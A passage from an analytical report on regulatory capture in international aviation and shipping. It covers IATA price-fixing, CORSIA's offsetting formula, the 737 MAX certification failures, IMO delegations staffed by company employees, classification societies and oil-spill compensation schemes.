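For three decades IATA's main business was fixing prices. The governments at Chicago could not agree on who should set international fares. In 1946 the Bermuda Agreement between Britain and the United States left fares to conferences of IATA's member airlines, subject to both governments' approval. Other countries copied the arrangement, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board exempted the conferences from antitrust law.

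The airlines on a group of routes met, agreed on fares unanimously and submitted them to their governments. Any airline could block a fare, so the least efficient carrier had great influence over the price. The conferences also regulated comfort, because airlines that couldn't compete on price would compete on legroom and food. In 1958 the members quarrelled over how lavish a sandwich could be in the new economy class. IATA inspectors looked for secret discounts, and IATA fined offenders.

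This was a cartel, and price-fixing is one of the favours on Stigler's list. Whether the airlines captured their regulators is less clear, because many governments owned their national airline and wanted high fares to protect it, which effectively made them members of the cartel. The cartel weakened when outsiders undercut its fares, such as charter companies and the Icelandic airline Loftleiðir, which stayed out of the transatlantic fare agreements. In 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board threatened to withdraw the antitrust exemption, and IATA made fare-setting optional for its members. American and European authorities ended most of the remaining exemption in 2007.

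### Waiving the liability limits

The airlines' record on compensation for crashes is much better. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped what an airline owed for a passenger's death at about $8,300, unless the family could prove wilful misconduct. A 1955 protocol doubled the cap, and the doubled cap was still the treaty limit on many routes in the 1990s. Airlines serving the United States had accepted a limit of $75,000 by private agreement in 1966, when the US government threatened to leave the convention. Governments negotiated higher treaty limits in 1971 and 1975, but too few of them ratified the agreements.

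Japanese airlines gave up the cap on their liability in 1992. In October 1995 IATA's members drew up an agreement under which each airline that signed would waive it too. A follow-up agreement committed airlines to pay proven losses up to 100,000 special drawing rights (an international accounting unit, then worth roughly $140,000) without disputing fault. Governments put essentially the same system into the Montreal Convention in 1999. Airlines were liable without fault up to 100,000 units, and liable without a fixed cap above that unless they could prove they were not to blame. The convention came into force in 2003, eight years after the IATA agreement.

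The airlines were under pressure. American courts and politicians disliked the cap, the European Union was preparing its own law, and another American threat to leave the convention could have exposed airlines to a different liability rule in every country. Crashes were also rare enough that the extra insurance cost little per ticket. Still, the change let families recover sums that the treaty denied them. Like DuPont when it supported limits on CFCs, the airlines moved early because they expected a worse rule if they waited.

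### Who sits on the environmental committee

Safety and compensation cost airlines little compared with fuel, and critics who accuse the industry of capturing ICAO focus on climate policy. ICAO's climate work goes through its Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, which advises the Council on noise and emissions. As of September 2025, ICAO listed 34 member states and 20 observers on the committee. Nine of the observers are non-governmental bodies. Seven of these represent airlines, business aviation, airports, air traffic control providers, manufacturers or fuel producers, one represents pilots, and one, the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation (ICSA), represents environmental groups.

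*Overview of the Thirteenth Cycle of the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection* (Lunter and Dickson, 2025) reports that observers take no part in the committee's final decisions. But members and observers nominate the more than 1,200 experts who contribute to its work, much of it in technical working groups. Under a confidentiality agreement, the committee's discussions stay private until the Council approves the results and decides what to publish.

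InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) makes the fullest case against these arrangements. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, found that industry delegates outnumbered those from environmental groups 14 to 1 at the committee's meeting in February 2025. Industry supplied about 31% of delegates across four such meetings. If that share held in 2025, about 89 of the 286 attendees came from industry and about six from environmental groups. Delegates sign non-disclosure agreements, the press cannot attend, and the committee does not release the papers that organisations submit. The UN climate talks and the International Maritime Organization do not require non-disclosure agreements.

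InfluenceMap concludes that there is a "strong case" of policy capture under the OECD's definition, under which decisions mainly reflect the interests of a narrow group. That definition is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires that the industry caused the result. Counting industry representatives can't show causation, since observers have no vote and one well-prepared engineer may have more influence than twenty lobbyists. ICAO's secrecy is the more serious problem, because outsiders can't see the papers that would show who asked for what.

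Some of this secrecy is probably justified, because manufacturers would be unwilling to share performance data for unfinished designs if rivals could read it. But the ozone panel also handles commercial secrets, and it publishes its members' interests and delivers its reports without governments editing them. ICSA (2019) asked for open meetings, access to documents and an end to invitation-only observer status, none of which would require a manufacturer to publish a design. InfluenceMap reports that in 2025 members proposed a group to discuss the committee's governance.

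### The aircraft CO2 standard

The committee agreed on the first CO2 standard for aircraft in 2016, and the Council adopted it in March 2017. It limits an aircraft's fuel use relative to its size. According to Air Cargo News' *ICAO agrees new aircraft CO2 emissions standard* (2017), new designs had to comply from 2020, the standard would start to apply to existing designs in 2023, and manufacturers would have to stop building non-compliant aircraft in 2028 unless they modified them.

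According to ICSA's *ICAO’s CO2 Standard for New Aircraft*, the committee had agreed that the standard for new types should cut emissions by more than would happen without it, so the standard was meant to have depth.

Research by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit institute, suggests that ICAO's CO2 standard for aircraft had very little effect. 50SkyShades' *Airline industry set to show it is serious about CO2* quotes the ICCT's Daniel Rutherford, who calls the standard "a missed opportunity" that would reduce fuel consumption by only 4% over 12 years. ICCT's *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (2025) puts the average improvement in new aircraft from 1960 to 2019 at 1.3% a year. Over 12 years, that rate would cut fuel consumption by about 15%, nearly four times the 4% expected from the standard. The average aircraft delivered in 2019 was already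 6% better than the 2028 limit.

Old designs can fail the standard even when the average passes, and the standard may push some of them out of production. Governments have made allowances even for these designs. In 2024 the US Congress gave Boeing's 767 freighter, a design from the early 1980s, five extra years under the American version of the rule.

The historical trend is also an unreliable forecast. In 2025 the ICCT reported that fuel efficiency had stopped improving because manufacturers were launching so few new aircraft types. Launches had fallen from a peak of six a year in the late 1990s to less than one a year after 2020. Measured against a flat trend, a 4% cut looks less trivial. But the slowdown makes the missed opportunity bigger, because a demanding limit might have given manufacturers a reason to launch something new. The committee's terms of reference discourage such a limit.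 The committee has to consider technical feasibility, economic reasonableness and environmental benefit, and a limit based on technology that manufacturers have already proved will always follow the market.

In February 2025 the committee recommended tightening the limit by 10% for large aircraft and 3% for small ones. The average 2019 aircraft would fail a limit 10% lower. However, the new limit would not apply to designs already in production until 2035, by which time aircraft should have improved again.

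Manufacturers sat on the working groups and got a standard they could easily meet, so it is reasonable to suspect industry influence. But the United States, France, Germany, Brazil and Canada all have large aircraft or engine makers, and their governments may have wanted a mild standard without much persuasion. The two explanations are hard to separate because the committee's papers are not public.

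### CORSIA and its formula

ICAO's main climate measure is the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which the Assembly adopted in October 2016. It requires airlines to buy credits for part of their emissions but does not limit how much they emit. Each credit stands for one tonne of CO2 that somebody else has avoided or removed. Airlines measure their own fuel use, hire an accredited verifier to check the figures and report them to their government.

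Each year's obligation depends on a single growth factor for the whole industry:

growth factor = (E − B) / E

airline's obligation = airline's emissions × growth factor

Here E is the year's total emissions on the routes that CORSIA covers, and B is a fixed baseline. If E is below B, nobody owes anything. The factor for 2024, the first above zero, was 0.15405257, according to ICAO's *Implementing Aviation’s Global Market-based Measure* (2026).

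An airline that emitted 1,000,000 tonnes on covered routes in 2024 therefore has to offset about 154,000 tonnes. If it used approved low-carbon fuel that saved 4,000 tonnes, it needs 150,000 credits. It adds up its obligations over three years and settles them together.

The growth factor is the same for every airline. A carrier that shrank in 2024 owes 15.4% of its emissions, and so does one that doubled in size. This makes the scheme simple, but it weakens the incentive to burn less fuel, since avoiding a tonne of emissions saves an airline only 0.154 of a credit. At an illustrative price of $20 a credit, that is about $3 a tonne. (The formula is due to give some weight to each airline's own growth from 2033.)

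### The change of baseline

The baseline B determines how much airlines must offset. In 2016 governments defined it as the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. Then the pandemic grounded most international flights, and 2020 emissions collapsed. IATA asked ICAO to use 2019 alone, because the average would now require airlines to offset far more than planned. In June 2020 the Council agreed to this for the pilot phase, 2021 to 2023. In 2022 the Assembly set the baseline at 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024.

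The published growth factor allows a comparison of these rules. With the baseline at 85% of 2019 emissions, a factor of 0.154 means emissions on covered routes in 2024 were about 0.5% above their 2019 level. The table applies each baseline to the airline with 1,000,000 tonnes. It assumes 2020 emissions were 60% below their 2019 level, which is roughly right.

| Baseline | Level relative to 2019 | Growth factor for 2024 | Tonnes the airline must offset |
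|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 (the 2016 rule) | 70% | 0.303 | 303,000 |
| 2019 alone (what airlines asked for) | 100% | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| 85% of 2019 (the rule in force) | 85% | 0.154 | 154,000 |

The change removed the obligation in the pilot phase. The growth factor was zero in all three years, so airlines bought no credits. Under the original average, they would almost certainly have owed some for 2023, when traffic had largely recovered.

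InfluenceMap counts this as the industry weakening a rule that it had proposed and helped to develop. IATA asked for the change and the Council made it within months, which supports the charge. But the airlines had a fair point, since nobody in 2016 meant the baseline to fall by 30% because of a virus. The later move to 85% also took back much of what the airlines had gained, so this was not the lasting shift that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires. However, the later baseline did not make up for the three years without offsetting.

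### Participation and the shortage of credits

About 130 states take part voluntarily in CORSIA in 2026. The scheme covers a route only if the states at both ends participate, so it leaves out many flights to China and Russia, which declined to join the voluntary phases. In 2027, participation becomes compulsory for most states with large aviation sectors, with exemptions for the poorest countries, small islands and landlocked developing countries. ICAO expects four more states to join that year.

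More states report emissions than participate. According to African Pilot (2026), 128 states submitted emissions data for 2024, covering 99% of the total, and ICAO estimated the figures for ten more.

The immediate problem is a shortage of usable credits. Airlines need about 200 million (range 170 to 240 million) for 2024 to 2026 and have until January 2028 to hand them in. Plenty of projects could supply them, but a project's host country must first sign a letter of authorisation promising not to count the same reduction towards its own climate target. In the second quarter of 2026, ICAO counted only 35 to 45 million credits with such letters.

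In June 2026 IATA launched an alliance to increase the supply of credits to between 225 and 250 million by spring 2027 (IATA 2026). Airbus and several governments, including those of the United Kingdom, Guyana and Zambia, had joined by the end of that month. ICAO joined on 13 October. By then the alliance had more than 80 participants, and letters covered 72 million credits (Thome 2026, *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply*).

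Regulators rarely join campaigns started by the industry they regulate. On the favourable reading, the alliance is helping to carry out the rule. More letters do not change any airline's obligation, and if credits run out, governments may feel pressure to relax the scheme again. The alliance's stated work also includes guarding against double counting. But ICAO also decides which kinds of credit are eligible, and its commitment to finding some 200 million credits quickly gives it a reason to be less strict about which ones represent real reductions. ICAO could reduce that risk by keeping the people who assess credits separate from those who work with the alliance.

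### One global rule

Airlines want ICAO to be the only body that regulates the climate effects of international flights, and a joint statement that IATA (2025) promoted during that year's UN climate talks called on governments to reaffirm that role. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, argued that separate taxes and levies would not reduce emissions and would divert money from investments that do. The industry also warns about competition, because a tax in one region may simply send passengers through airports elsewhere.

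The dispute is mainly with the European Union, whose emissions trading system makes airlines pay for emissions on flights within Europe. According to CAPA, ICAO warned in July 2026 that widening the system could undermine CORSIA. In June, European airlines had also opposed any expansion. InfluenceMap sees this agreement between ICAO and the airlines as part of the problem, because a UN agency is urging its members to adopt the industry's position on tax.

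A single rule makes most sense when countries would otherwise set incompatible ones, for example for radio frequencies. Airlines can work with different carbon prices on different routes, though at a cost, and they already meet American security requirements that go beyond ICAO's. Europe's attempt to charge foreign airlines also supports the critics, because it put much of the pressure on ICAO to produce a global scheme. If ICAO had been the sole authority from the beginning, the airlines might have had no global scheme to defend. Heffernan and Schwartz note that the EU has threatened to bring its wider system back if CORSIA falls behind schedule.

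DuPont also wanted one international rule in place of national ones, for similar competitive reasons. The ozone treaty became much stricter within five years, which made giving up national action worthwhile. CORSIA produced its first obligations only for 2024, eight years after its adoption, so governments that gave up their own measures for it would have gained much less.

### Boeing, the FAA and the 737 MAX

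ICAO sets minimum standards for airworthiness, but a national authority has to certify each aircraft design. For Boeing that authority is the FAA, which has long relied on the manufacturer's own employees for much of the checking. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing and deal with them directly. From 2009 it delegated authority to Boeing, which chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA.

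The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 and delegated most of the detailed work to Boeing. The plane had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. During development Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, though it still relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

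Boeing had kept important facts from the FAA. The US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

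The other concealment involved a decision that the FAA had kept for itself, on how much training pilots would need. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for that decision about the expanded scope of MCAS, and it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. The FAA had left MCAS out of the training requirements, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had a strong incentive to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to need simulator sessions. The FAA's control of the decision did not help, because the agency relied on Boeing for the facts.

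Other countries had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the MAX, as aviation agreements encourage them to do. After the second crash, China was the first to ground the aircraft, and many others followed. The FAA grounded it only on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash. European regulators did their own review before they let the MAX fly again in January 2021.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA also cannot delegate its review of critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA still delegates work, partly because it would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace Boeing's.

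The FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX a few minutes after take-off. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without four bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the removal. The FAA's own staff had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate. In September 2025 the agency began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again.

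## Firms in national delegations and as ship inspectors: the International Maritime Organization

At ICAO, companies work mainly as observers and technical experts. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a shipping company's employee can also represent a country as a member of its delegation. Private firms also do much of the ship inspection, and the shipowners they inspect pay their fees.

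### Flag states and private registries

The IMO has no inspectors of its own, so a ship's flag state, the country that registers it, has to apply IMO rules to the ship. Levinson, in *Greenhouse Gases and Open Registries*, calls regulation by flag states "often nominal".

An open registry accepts ships regardless of their owners' nationality. Transparency International (2018), the anti-corruption group, reports that open registries held 13% of ships when the IMO began work in 1958 and about 75% sixty years later. They compete for owners by offering low taxes, light regulation and secrecy about ownership. Five of them (Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas) had 52% of the world's fleet in 2018. According to the group's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change*, these five also paid 43.5% of member states' contributions to the IMO, because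 contributions depend mainly on registered tonnage.

Fleet size also matters in lawmaking. Each member state has one vote, but an IMO convention typically takes effect only when enough states with enough tonnage have ratified it. Amendments to the main pollution treaty, MARPOL, fail if parties with half the world's tonnage object. On the 2018 figures, the five registries could have blocked an amendment by themselves.

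Some governments hire a company to run their shipping registry. An American firm, International Registries, Inc., runs the Marshall Islands' registry. Even landlocked Mongolia has one, which The New York Review of Books traced to a company with an address in Singapore. Such companies earn fees from shipowners, who can move their ships to another flag if they dislike the service, and the government gets a share of the fees. InfluenceMap put the Marshall Islands' share at about 10% of the state's yearly revenue, excluding aid.

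International Registries says on its website that the Marshall Islands' active delegation "gives a voice to owners and operators" of ships under its flag (*RMI Delegation Activities at IMO*, 2025).

### Company staff who speak for states

In 2015 Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, came to London to tell the IMO that shipping emissions threatened his country's survival. Climate Home's *The tax-free shipping company that took control of a country’s UN mission* reports that he found strangers in his country's seats. Two years later, by Transparency International's count, eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 delegates at a meeting of the IMO's environment committee still worked for the company that runs the country's ship registry.

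Nothing in the IMO's rules prevents this. In *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, Psaraftis and Kontovas draw on their experience of the environment committee and on its lists of participants. They found that a delegate needs only the delegation's consent and need not be a citizen of the country. Advisers from companies can speak if the government has cleared what they will say, and they can join a different delegation at the next meeting. The list of participants may omit their employer and name only the body that sent them, so a shipping company's manager might appear as a representative of the Hellenic Chamber of Shipping.

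Two campaign reports brought these practices to wider attention. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) found that 31% of national delegations at the environment committee's latest meeting at the time included business interests. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* (2017) gives the count as 31 of 100 states. InfluenceMap also scored companies and trade associations on their support for climate rules, using their websites, social media and chief executives' statements. It concluded that the industry had captured the process.

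Transparency International assessed the IMO against nine indicators of transparency, accountability and integrity. It reviewed documents, consulted more than 20 people from government, business and civil society, and sent the IMO a questionnaire. At the latest meetings of the five main committees, trade associations outnumbered civil society groups 312 to 64. Delegates did not have to declare outside employment or follow a code of conduct.

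A small delegation can also speak at length. According to data in InfluenceMap's *Decision time for the IMO on climate* (2018), the Cook Islands sent only seven delegates in total to three meetings of the environment committee but spoke for 43 minutes, while Germany and France together spoke for less than 41. DeSmog (2021) reported that Ian Finley, who spoke for the Cook Islands, had previously represented Panama and also worked for a trade association of tanker owners. Campaigners criticised him for opposing measures on emissions.

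### Whether the delegates changed policy

The 2018 InfluenceMap report scored states from 0 to 100 on their support, between 2015 and 2017, for binding targets, efficiency standards and deep long-term cuts. Comparing those scores with the make-up of delegations gives a rough test of whether company staff lead a state to support weaker rules. The delegate counts below come from Transparency International for the Marshall Islands in July 2017, and from Psaraftis and Kontovas for the other states in April 2018. They cover only the companies and shipowners' associations that the two sources name, so the true numbers may be higher.

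| State | Delegates from industry | Climate score |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 8 of 12 | 100 |
| Greece | 4 of 10 | 59 |
| Denmark | 6 of 24 | 76 |
| Brazil | 5 of 21 | 6 |
| Japan | 7 of 45 | 24 |

The state with the most company staff in its delegation had the highest score. De Brum's intervention probably explains this, since a government that cares enough can take back control of its position, whoever sits on its delegation. Marshall Islands diplomats also led a push for stronger targets in 2023, according to Lloyd's List. Denmark's delegates included four from the container line Maersk, which InfluenceMap itself praised for its position on climate.

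Brazil looks like a better case for the critics, though the mining company Vale may have affected Brazil's tactics without determining its policy. Vale, a huge user of cargo ships, sent 13 delegates to the committee's meetings between 2015 and 2017, more than any other company. InfluenceMap inferred that corporate interests largely drove Brazil's opposition. But Brazil based that opposition on the principle that richer countries should do more, which developing countries have long defended in climate talks. It had resisted mandatory efficiency rules in 2011 alongside China, India and Saudi Arabia. By December 2026 Brazil and China both supported a price on shipping emissions.

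Psaraftis and Kontovas call the scoring method simplistic because a state lost points for raising a technical or safety objection even if the objection was sound. InfluenceMap's delegate counts have problems too. It described three of Panama's delegates as staff of a company that ran the registry, but the body it named, the Panama Maritime Authority, is a government agency.

The industry denied the charge. In The Maritime Executive's *Corporate Capture of the IMO?* (2017), an official of the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the main shipowners' association, said that the industry had helped persuade governments to adopt a climate strategy. He added that national delegations also include seafarers' unions and environmental groups. In Marine Link's *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’ Report* (2017), the IMO's Secretary-General, Kitack Lim, replied that the make-up of a delegation was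 "entirely a matter for the countries themselves". This is legally correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint that citizens can't tell who is speaking for them.

Psaraftis and Kontovas looked for evidence that the industry was deliberately stalling and found none, but they conceded that intent would be nearly impossible to prove. They think disagreement among states better explains the slow pace. Their finding does not rule out stalling, since hidden affiliations would also hide the evidence. Shipping interests have sometimes prevailed at the IMO. In 2004 Greece, whose shipowners control the world's largest fleet, persuaded the IMO to reverse a decision to require double hulls on bulk carriers.

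### Partial reforms to transparency

In 2018 twelve countries, including the open registries of Liberia and the Bahamas, asked the IMO's Council to open its work to the public and to examine the role of industry bodies. The Council set up a working group and allowed governments and observers to publish their own papers before a meeting. Another group, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Panama and the Marshall Islands, objected to the working group even discussing public access or the role of industry. The Marshall Islands therefore resisted closer scrutiny of delegations, although it wanted the strictest climate targets.

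IMO now releases some papers to the public before a session. The cover of its *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026), for example, has the box for pre-session release ticked. Early publication helps outsiders follow the arguments but doesn't show who employs the people making them.

Restrictions on reporting have been harder to loosen. An editor at Climate Home News wrote in 2021 that covering the IMO had led to a two-year ban from the organization. Apuzzo and Hurtes (2021) reported in *Tasked to Fight Climate Change, Secretive U.N. Agency Does the Opposite* that the IMO typically barred journalists from quoting speakers by name. Psaraftis and Kontovas propose recording all meetings, listing every delegate's real employer and barring advisers from taking the floor. They would also bar a company from bidding for a study if its staff had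 helped to set the study's terms. They doubt that states would agree to most of these changes.

### Oil discharges and tanker equipment

Firms have a better record at the IMO as enforcers, at least where the rule is easy to enforce. The evidence comes from oil tankers, which used to routinely pump oily water into the sea. After a tanker delivered its cargo, about 0.4% of the oil still clung to the tanks, or some 400 tons on an average voyage. The crew washed some tanks with seawater and filled others with seawater as ballast to keep the ship stable, then pumped the mixture overboard before the next port.

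MARPOL addressed the problem in two ways. First, it limited what crews could discharge. Within 50 miles of land, discharged water had to leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a tanker could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. For a tanker with a capacity of 100,000 tons, the voyage limit was less than 7 tons, so a crew that obeyed it would have eliminated about 98% of the pollution.

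MARPOL's second approach was to require equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. By the early 1990s, nearly every tanker had the equipment its age required, while operators often broke the limits. Because both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, Mitchell attributes the gap to how the rules worked. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil Into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) gives the details and costs.

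| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to break the rule | Every voyage | Mainly when building or refitting the ship |
| How others could detect a breach | Patrols at sea, or suspiciously clean tanks at a loading port | Inspection in a shipyard or any port |
| Likely consequence | Prosecution, in many cases only by the flag state | No certificate, or detention in port |
| Cost to the owner | Little, and careful washing could save $17,000 of oil a voyage | $5 million a ship for segregated tanks, plus $1,500 a voyage |

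The result is surprising given the costs. Careful washing saved valuable oil, but mainly for the cargo's owner. Many tankers belonged to independent owners who carried other people's oil, so their captains had little reason to spend extra time on washing. Segregated tanks earned the shipowner nothing.

Owners installed the tanks anyway because they could not easily get a working ship without them. An owner who wanted to leave out the tanks had to find a shipyard willing to build an illegal tanker, a classification society willing to certify it and an insurer willing to cover it. None of these firms would have shared in the saving, and each would have risked its own business. Even if the ship were launched, any port could detain it, and a detained tanker loses money every day. Governments mostly had to add one item to checks that private firms already made.

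Firms complied better with the equipment rules, which they had resisted, than with the discharge limits, which they had helped to write. Oil companies had helped to propose the discharge limits and supported them as the cheaper option. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more. The equipment rules also made owners buy equipment they would not otherwise have bought. High oil prices in the 1970s could explain why some owners installed crude oil washing, but not why they paid for segregated tanks.

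This success depended on equipment that worked whether or not the crew cared. A separate ballast tank keeps oil and water apart by its structure. But crews have to switch on the separators that clean oily waste from engine rooms, and some have run a pipe around them. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million in the United States over discharges of this kind. Chen's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* makes a related criticism of newer rules meant to stop ships from spreading invasive species, which is that regulators check whether a ship has an approved treatment system but seldom check whether the water it releases is clean. The same distinction would apply to rules that require limits to be built into AI chips.

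### Classification societies

A classification society sets technical standards for ships and surveys them during construction and throughout their working lives. The first was set up in London in 1760 to tell insurers which ships were sound. Most flag states now also authorise these societies to issue the certificates that IMO treaties require. A surveyor from Lloyd's Register or Norway's DNV may therefore act in a single inspection as both a private adviser to insurers and the agent of a government.

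The shipowner chooses and pays the classification society, and can switch to a competitor if unhappy. This gives surveyors a reason to be lenient, as it would for auditors whom AI developers chose and paid. But certificates are of little use to shipowners if insurers and cargo owners distrust them. How much this discourages leniency depends on whether insurers and cargo owners can tell a careful survey from a careless one before a ship sinks. They could see whether a tanker had separate ballast tanks, but not how much a surveyor overlooked inside them.

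The societies also help to write the rules they apply. Their international association submitted more papers to the IMO between 2010 and about 2019 than any member state except the United States, Japan and Germany. In April 2018 DNV GL (now DNV) had ten people at the environment committee: four with Germany, four with Norway and two with the association. The Korean Register of Shipping had ten too, half of them in South Korea's delegation. The societies sell advice to shipyards and shipowners, and some promote particular fuels. Psaraftis and Kontovas consider it a serious flaw that the societies can attend meetings in so many delegations, and would confine them to their own association's. That seems right, since the association can supply the expertise without letting one company speak through several delegations.

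### The Erika and the Prestige

On 12 December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was 24 years old and badly corroded, flew the Maltese flag and had a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA. In 2008 a French court convicted RINA, the oil company Total and two individuals. It found that RINA had carelessly renewed the certificate weeks before the ship sank. RINA claimed the immunity of a state because it had been acting for Malta. France's highest court rejected its appeal in 2012.

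The Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas, sank off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had classed it. Spain sued the bureau in New York for around $1 billion and lost after nine years, when an appeals court ruled in 2012 that Spain had not produced enough evidence that the bureau had been reckless.

The two outcomes left it unclear what a society owes to people outside its contract. Societies object to broad liability because their fees are tiny compared with the cost of an oil spill, and a single judgment could bankrupt one. That is a reasonable argument for capping liability, but not for complete protection, under which a careless society would risk only its reputation.

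The European Union tightened its law after both accidents. Governments that use a classification society can recover compensation from it when its gross negligence causes a loss, and the European Commission can fine societies or withdraw their recognition. The EU also brought forward the phase-out of single-hulled tankers.

### Port inspections and published lists

Port inspections provide a check that neither the owner nor the flag state controls. Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* cites a 1993 European Commission report that criticised some flag states for failing to make ships meet international standards. A country whose coast is at risk can inspect visiting foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. Since 1982, a group of mainly European maritime authorities has coordinated these inspections under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum.

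The group publishes the results. It places flag states on white, grey and black lists according to how often inspectors detain their ships over three years, and it also rates classification societies. These ratings feed into each ship's risk profile. Inspectors examine a high-risk ship about every six months and may leave a low-risk one for two or three years. An owner who chooses a bad flag or a lax society therefore loses time in port, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban.

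The lists gave registries a reason to compete on quality. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, both with privately run registries, have been on the white list for years, presumably because their customers would leave if they were removed. Competition between registries can raise standards when outsiders publish quality ratings and a poor rating costs shipowners money. Without such ratings, owners are more likely to choose a registry for its low price and leniency.

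Port inspections also have limits. Inspectors in several countries had examined the Erika in the two years before it sank, but a visit lasts hours, and nobody can inspect the inside of a full tank. The lists also work only on ships that use well-policed ports. *U.S. FMC Launches Investigation Into Flags of Convenience Amid Growing Safety Concerns*, from the trade site gCaptain, describes "shadow fleets" that operate outside the normal system to evade sanctions. The owners of those ships still have reason to pay for a registry with lax checks.

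### Who pays for an oil spill

Industry moved faster than governments on compensation. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain and France had no simple way to recover their costs. Seven oil companies responded in 1969 with the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution, or TOVALOP. Owners who joined promised to reimburse governments for cleanup costs, initially up to $10 million per accident. Cargo owners added further compensation in 1971. Within a few years TOVALOP covered almost every tanker.

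Governments had also negotiated a liability treaty in 1969, but it did not take effect until 1975, so TOVALOP provided protection for about six years before the treaty did. The companies set low limits, and they acted early because they hoped to head off harsher national laws. The airlines that waived their liability caps also did so because the alternative looked worse. The companies closed the voluntary schemes in 1997, when enough countries had joined the treaties.

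Under the treaties, the shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit. An international fund covers further losses up to a higher limit. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country pay for the fund, in proportion to the amount they receive. For example, if the fund needed £30 million and contributors had received 1.5 billion tonnes, they would pay 2 pence per tonne, and a refinery that had received 10 million tonnes would owe £200,000. Governments run the fund, so the companies that pay for it don't vote on claims.

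The arrangement compensates victims without a long search for who was at fault. It does less to prevent accidents, because companies pay the same rate whether they hire a rusty tanker or a good one. The compensation limits have also been too low for the worst spills. About €172 million was available for the Prestige spill, but Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion. In 2003 governments created a supplementary fund, also paid for by oil receivers, which raised the total to roughly $1 billion per accident in countries that join it.

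### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's largest current dispute is over climate. In 2023 its members set a goal of net-zero emissions from international shipping by about 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was meant to put that goal into practice. It would limit the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, with a looser and a stricter target that both tighten over time. A ship that met only the looser target would at first pay $100 for each tonne of emissions above the stricter one, and a ship that missed both would pay $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go to a fund for cleaner shipping and for developing countries.

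The environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. The United States left the talks, and Riviera's *From trade threats to climate costs* reports that the State Department hinted at retaliation in a memorandum. Before the adoption vote due that October, American officials threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes, but Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49.

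A majority at the IMO can adopt rules that ports then enforce even against ships from countries that object, according to Prehn (2025), a dissertation by a former industry delegate. The United States therefore could not avoid the framework by refusing to join, and opponents had to stop it from being adopted.

Opponents of the IMO's carbon-pricing framework have so far prevented its adoption. In spring 2026 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Argentina wanted weaker limits on fossil fuels, and Japan proposed dropping the carbon price, according to Splash247's *Delay tactics cast shadow over MEPC*. Only four states refused to discuss carbon pricing at all. On 4 December 2026 the IMO ended another week of talks without a vote. Most parties, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states, still backed the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks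 yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The article attributes the deadlock to strong opposition from mainly oil-producing nations.

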